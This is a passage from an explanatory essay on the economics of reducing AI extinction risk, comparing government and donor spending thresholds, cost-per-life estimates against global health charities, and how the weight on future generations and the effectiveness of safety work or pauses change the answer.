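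The size of the disagreement depends on how fast returns fall. If each doubling of spending removes the same amount of risk, the risk removed is k × ln(s), where s is spending per person and k measures how productive the work is. Another dollar then removes k/s, so it is worth spending more until

s = k × V × M.

The best budget is therefore proportional to M, so someone with an M of 3 wants three times the budget of someone who counts only the living. Returns fall faster in Jones's model, where tripling the stake less than doubled the best budget.

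A finance ministry could therefore find that the weight on future people doesn't affect whether to open an AI safety programme but greatly affects its size ten years later. Cheap early work is worth funding under every view, but the last project in a large budget is only just worth funding, so a change in M would add or remove that project first.

### Governments and donors have different alternatives

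So far the test has been whether people would rather keep the money. A charitable donor has a harder test because the money could go to another charity.

American agencies will support rules that cost around $10 million for each death they prevent. Governments also sometimes accept high costs in emergencies. Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was roughly 0.3%. With GDP at about $85,000 per person, that is about $3,400 each, or about $1.1 million per death prevented if the sacrifice removed a 0.3% risk of death for everyone. Jones doesn't suggest that 4% was the right amount.

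GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2022 that good global health programmes saved a life for about $4,500, or roughly 1/2,200 of $10 million. The gap narrows once foreigners count, because a safer AI system protects people everywhere. If the United States pays $10 million for each American life it expects to save from extinction, it can also expect to save about 23 people elsewhere, so the cost is roughly $410,000 per life worldwide. That is still about 90 times the cost per life of the health programmes, so an AI safety programme that only just passes the American test would need an M of about 90 to do as much good per dollar as they do.

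Most AI safety work that donors consider is thought to be far cheaper than this. In 2022 the forecaster Eli Lifland made rough estimates to test whether someone who gave no weight to future people should still put extinction risks first.

| Work | Cost per present life saved | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | $375 | $100 million a year for 30 years removes 1% of a 10% risk |
| Biological risk | $1,000 | A published figure of $250 billion for 1% of a 3% risk, made about 100 times more favourable |
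| Nuclear war | $1,250 | $25 billion removes 1% of a 40% risk of losing 5 billion people |
| Global health | $4,500 | GiveWell's estimate |

With 8 billion people alive, the AI calculation is $3 billion / (8 billion × 1% × 10%) = $375. The 10% and 3% are Toby Ord's estimates for this century. Lifland took the cost of reducing AI risk from an old estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and guessed that the spending would have to last 30 years.

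The biological figure is less reliable. It would be about $104,000 per life without Lifland's adjustment, and about $10,000 with the $25 billion figure used for nuclear war, which is still more than twice the cost per life of the health charities. Lifland warned that all the estimates could be wrong by a factor of 10 or 100. Lifland concluded that extinction work and the best nearer-term charities were roughly comparable for someone who counted only the living, so making extinction risks the clear priority might require caring about future people.

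One reader pointed out that even this was too favourable to extinction work, because many people now alive will have died of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century. In the simplified population used earlier, an average of 40% of today's people are still alive at any time in the next hundred years. If the risk is spread evenly over that period, $375 per person becomes about $940 per person now alive.

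Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made a more serious objection. He argued that the first $1 billion spent on reducing extinction risk was probably very effective, but that donors were likely to spend at least tens of billions over the following decades. A new donation adds to the end of that spending, where he thought it might do only a tenth to a hundredth as much good. The $375 then becomes $3,750 to $37,500, and a donor who counts only the living could easily prefer bednets. Todd thought that making extinction risk the top priority probably required counting future generations at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

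A smaller weight is enough for AI safety merely to equal bednets. At $37,500, M has to be about 8.3, which corresponds to a horizon of about 330 years. More generally, AI safety work does more good than a $4,500 bednet programme if its cost per present life is below $4,500 × M. That limit is about $11,000 for someone who counts the next century, $14,000 for someone who discounts welfare at 1% a year, and $112,000 for someone who counts a millennium. (These limits treat a child saved from malaria like an average person, although the child has more years left to live.)

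So a donor's choice of weight can matter even when a government's does not. At a risk of 5%, a national programme could be justified under every view discussed here, but a donor choosing between the same work and bednets would still need to decide how much weight to give people born in 2200.

The weight also affects which disasters a donor should try to prevent. A nuclear war that kills 5 billion of 8 billion people is about five-eighths as bad as extinction for someone who counts only the living. If M is 10 and humanity recovers, the war is only about one-sixteenth as bad as extinction. A donor who cares about future generations therefore has more reason to fund work on dangers that could leave no survivors, while one who doesn't should give more attention to smaller disasters. Some biological work is useful under both views. Research on vaccine technology, for instance, may help against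 an extreme pandemic and is very likely to help against ordinary ones.

### Uncertainty about effectiveness is larger still

The next table keeps the cost of the running example at a tenth of a year's consumption and varies the effectiveness of the effort, f, along with M.

| Fraction of risk removed (f) | M = 1 | M = 3 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 83% | 28% | 8.3% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 0.83% | 0.33% |
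| 10% | 0.83% | 0.28% | 0.083% | 0.033% |

Counting a millennium instead of only the living lowers the threshold 25-fold. Moving from the top row to the bottom lowers it 100-fold, and reasonable people could defend any row. Two people who agree about f but disagree about future generations may be closer on policy than two people who both count only the living but disagree about f.

The table also shows that the range of 0.03% to 0.8% applies only when f is 10%. When f is 1%, the choice of weight changes the spending decision for any risk between 0.33% and 8.3%, which includes most of the medians above. When f is 0.1%, the range is 3.3% to 83%. Someone who argues that the risk is obviously high enough to justify action, even without counting future people, is therefore also claiming that the action works fairly well.

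In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. Saving that many people through GiveWell's charities would cost at least $36 billion, so an institute that achieved the reduction for less would save lives at a lower cost than those charities, even if future people counted for nothing. But if the risk is 5%, the reduction would remove a fiftieth of it, and nobody knows whether better theorems would do that.

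One of Lifland's other figures, a cost of $125 to $1,250 per life for existential-risk work in general, had a similar gap. It came from a proposal about how much funders should be willing to pay for a given reduction in risk. Another reader objected that being willing to pay $100 million for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points doesn't show that $100 million can buy one.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so researchers can't compare places that had a safety programme with places that didn't. The nearest thing to evidence is expert judgement. Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts thought that, without further action, 18 of these risks were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. With pragmatic measures to reduce the risks, they thought five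 would be that likely, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

That suggests the experts expect ordinary precautions to help, but we can't get a value for f from it. A risk would drop off the list whether it fell from 11% to 9% or from 40% to 1%. "Catastrophic" here also includes a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and measures that prevent a financial disaster might do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

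In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 forecasts, the median expert thought a catastrophe by 2050 was five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. If a policy could turn the rapid-progress world into the slow-progress one, f might be as high as 80%. But progress could be slow because the technology is harder than people expected, and such a world may be safer for reasons that a government can't reproduce by slowing companies down.

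Some recent economic models contain even larger effects. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a 12-month pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, so f is about 47%. The model assumes this drop in order to set how productive safety research is, so it isn't evidence that a pause would work that well. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a two-year pause that everyone observes lowers the risk from 80% to 6.7%, so f is about 92%, assuming that AI development at full speed would take 18 months to run its course. If it would take 36 months, the same pause lowers the risk from 87% to 26%, which leaves about four times as much risk and makes f 70%.

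In the same model, a company that pauses alone reduces the risk less. If only the leading developer pauses to work on safety, and starts at the best time, the risk is 29% in the 18-month case and 49% in the 36-month case. A value of f for "a pause" is therefore hard to interpret unless we know who takes part.

Even if these figures were right, they wouldn't belong in the table above, which assumes a loss of 1% of consumption for ten years. A pause would instead delay whatever benefits AI would bring. The formula can still give a limit on the loss worth accepting from that delay. If a pause removed 47% of a 2.1% risk, people who count only the living should accept a loss of up to about 1.2 years of consumption each. With an M of 3, the limit rises to about 3.6 years.

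Forecasters could estimate f more directly by giving the chance of catastrophe with and without a specific programme at a stated price. Their answers would still be judgements, and they would need to be unusually precise. If the risk is 5%, a programme with an f of 1% lowers it to 4.95%, and one with an f of 0.1% lowers it to 4.995%. A panel that answers in whole percentages can't distinguish the two programmes, though the first would need only a tenth of the M that the second needs to justify the same spending.
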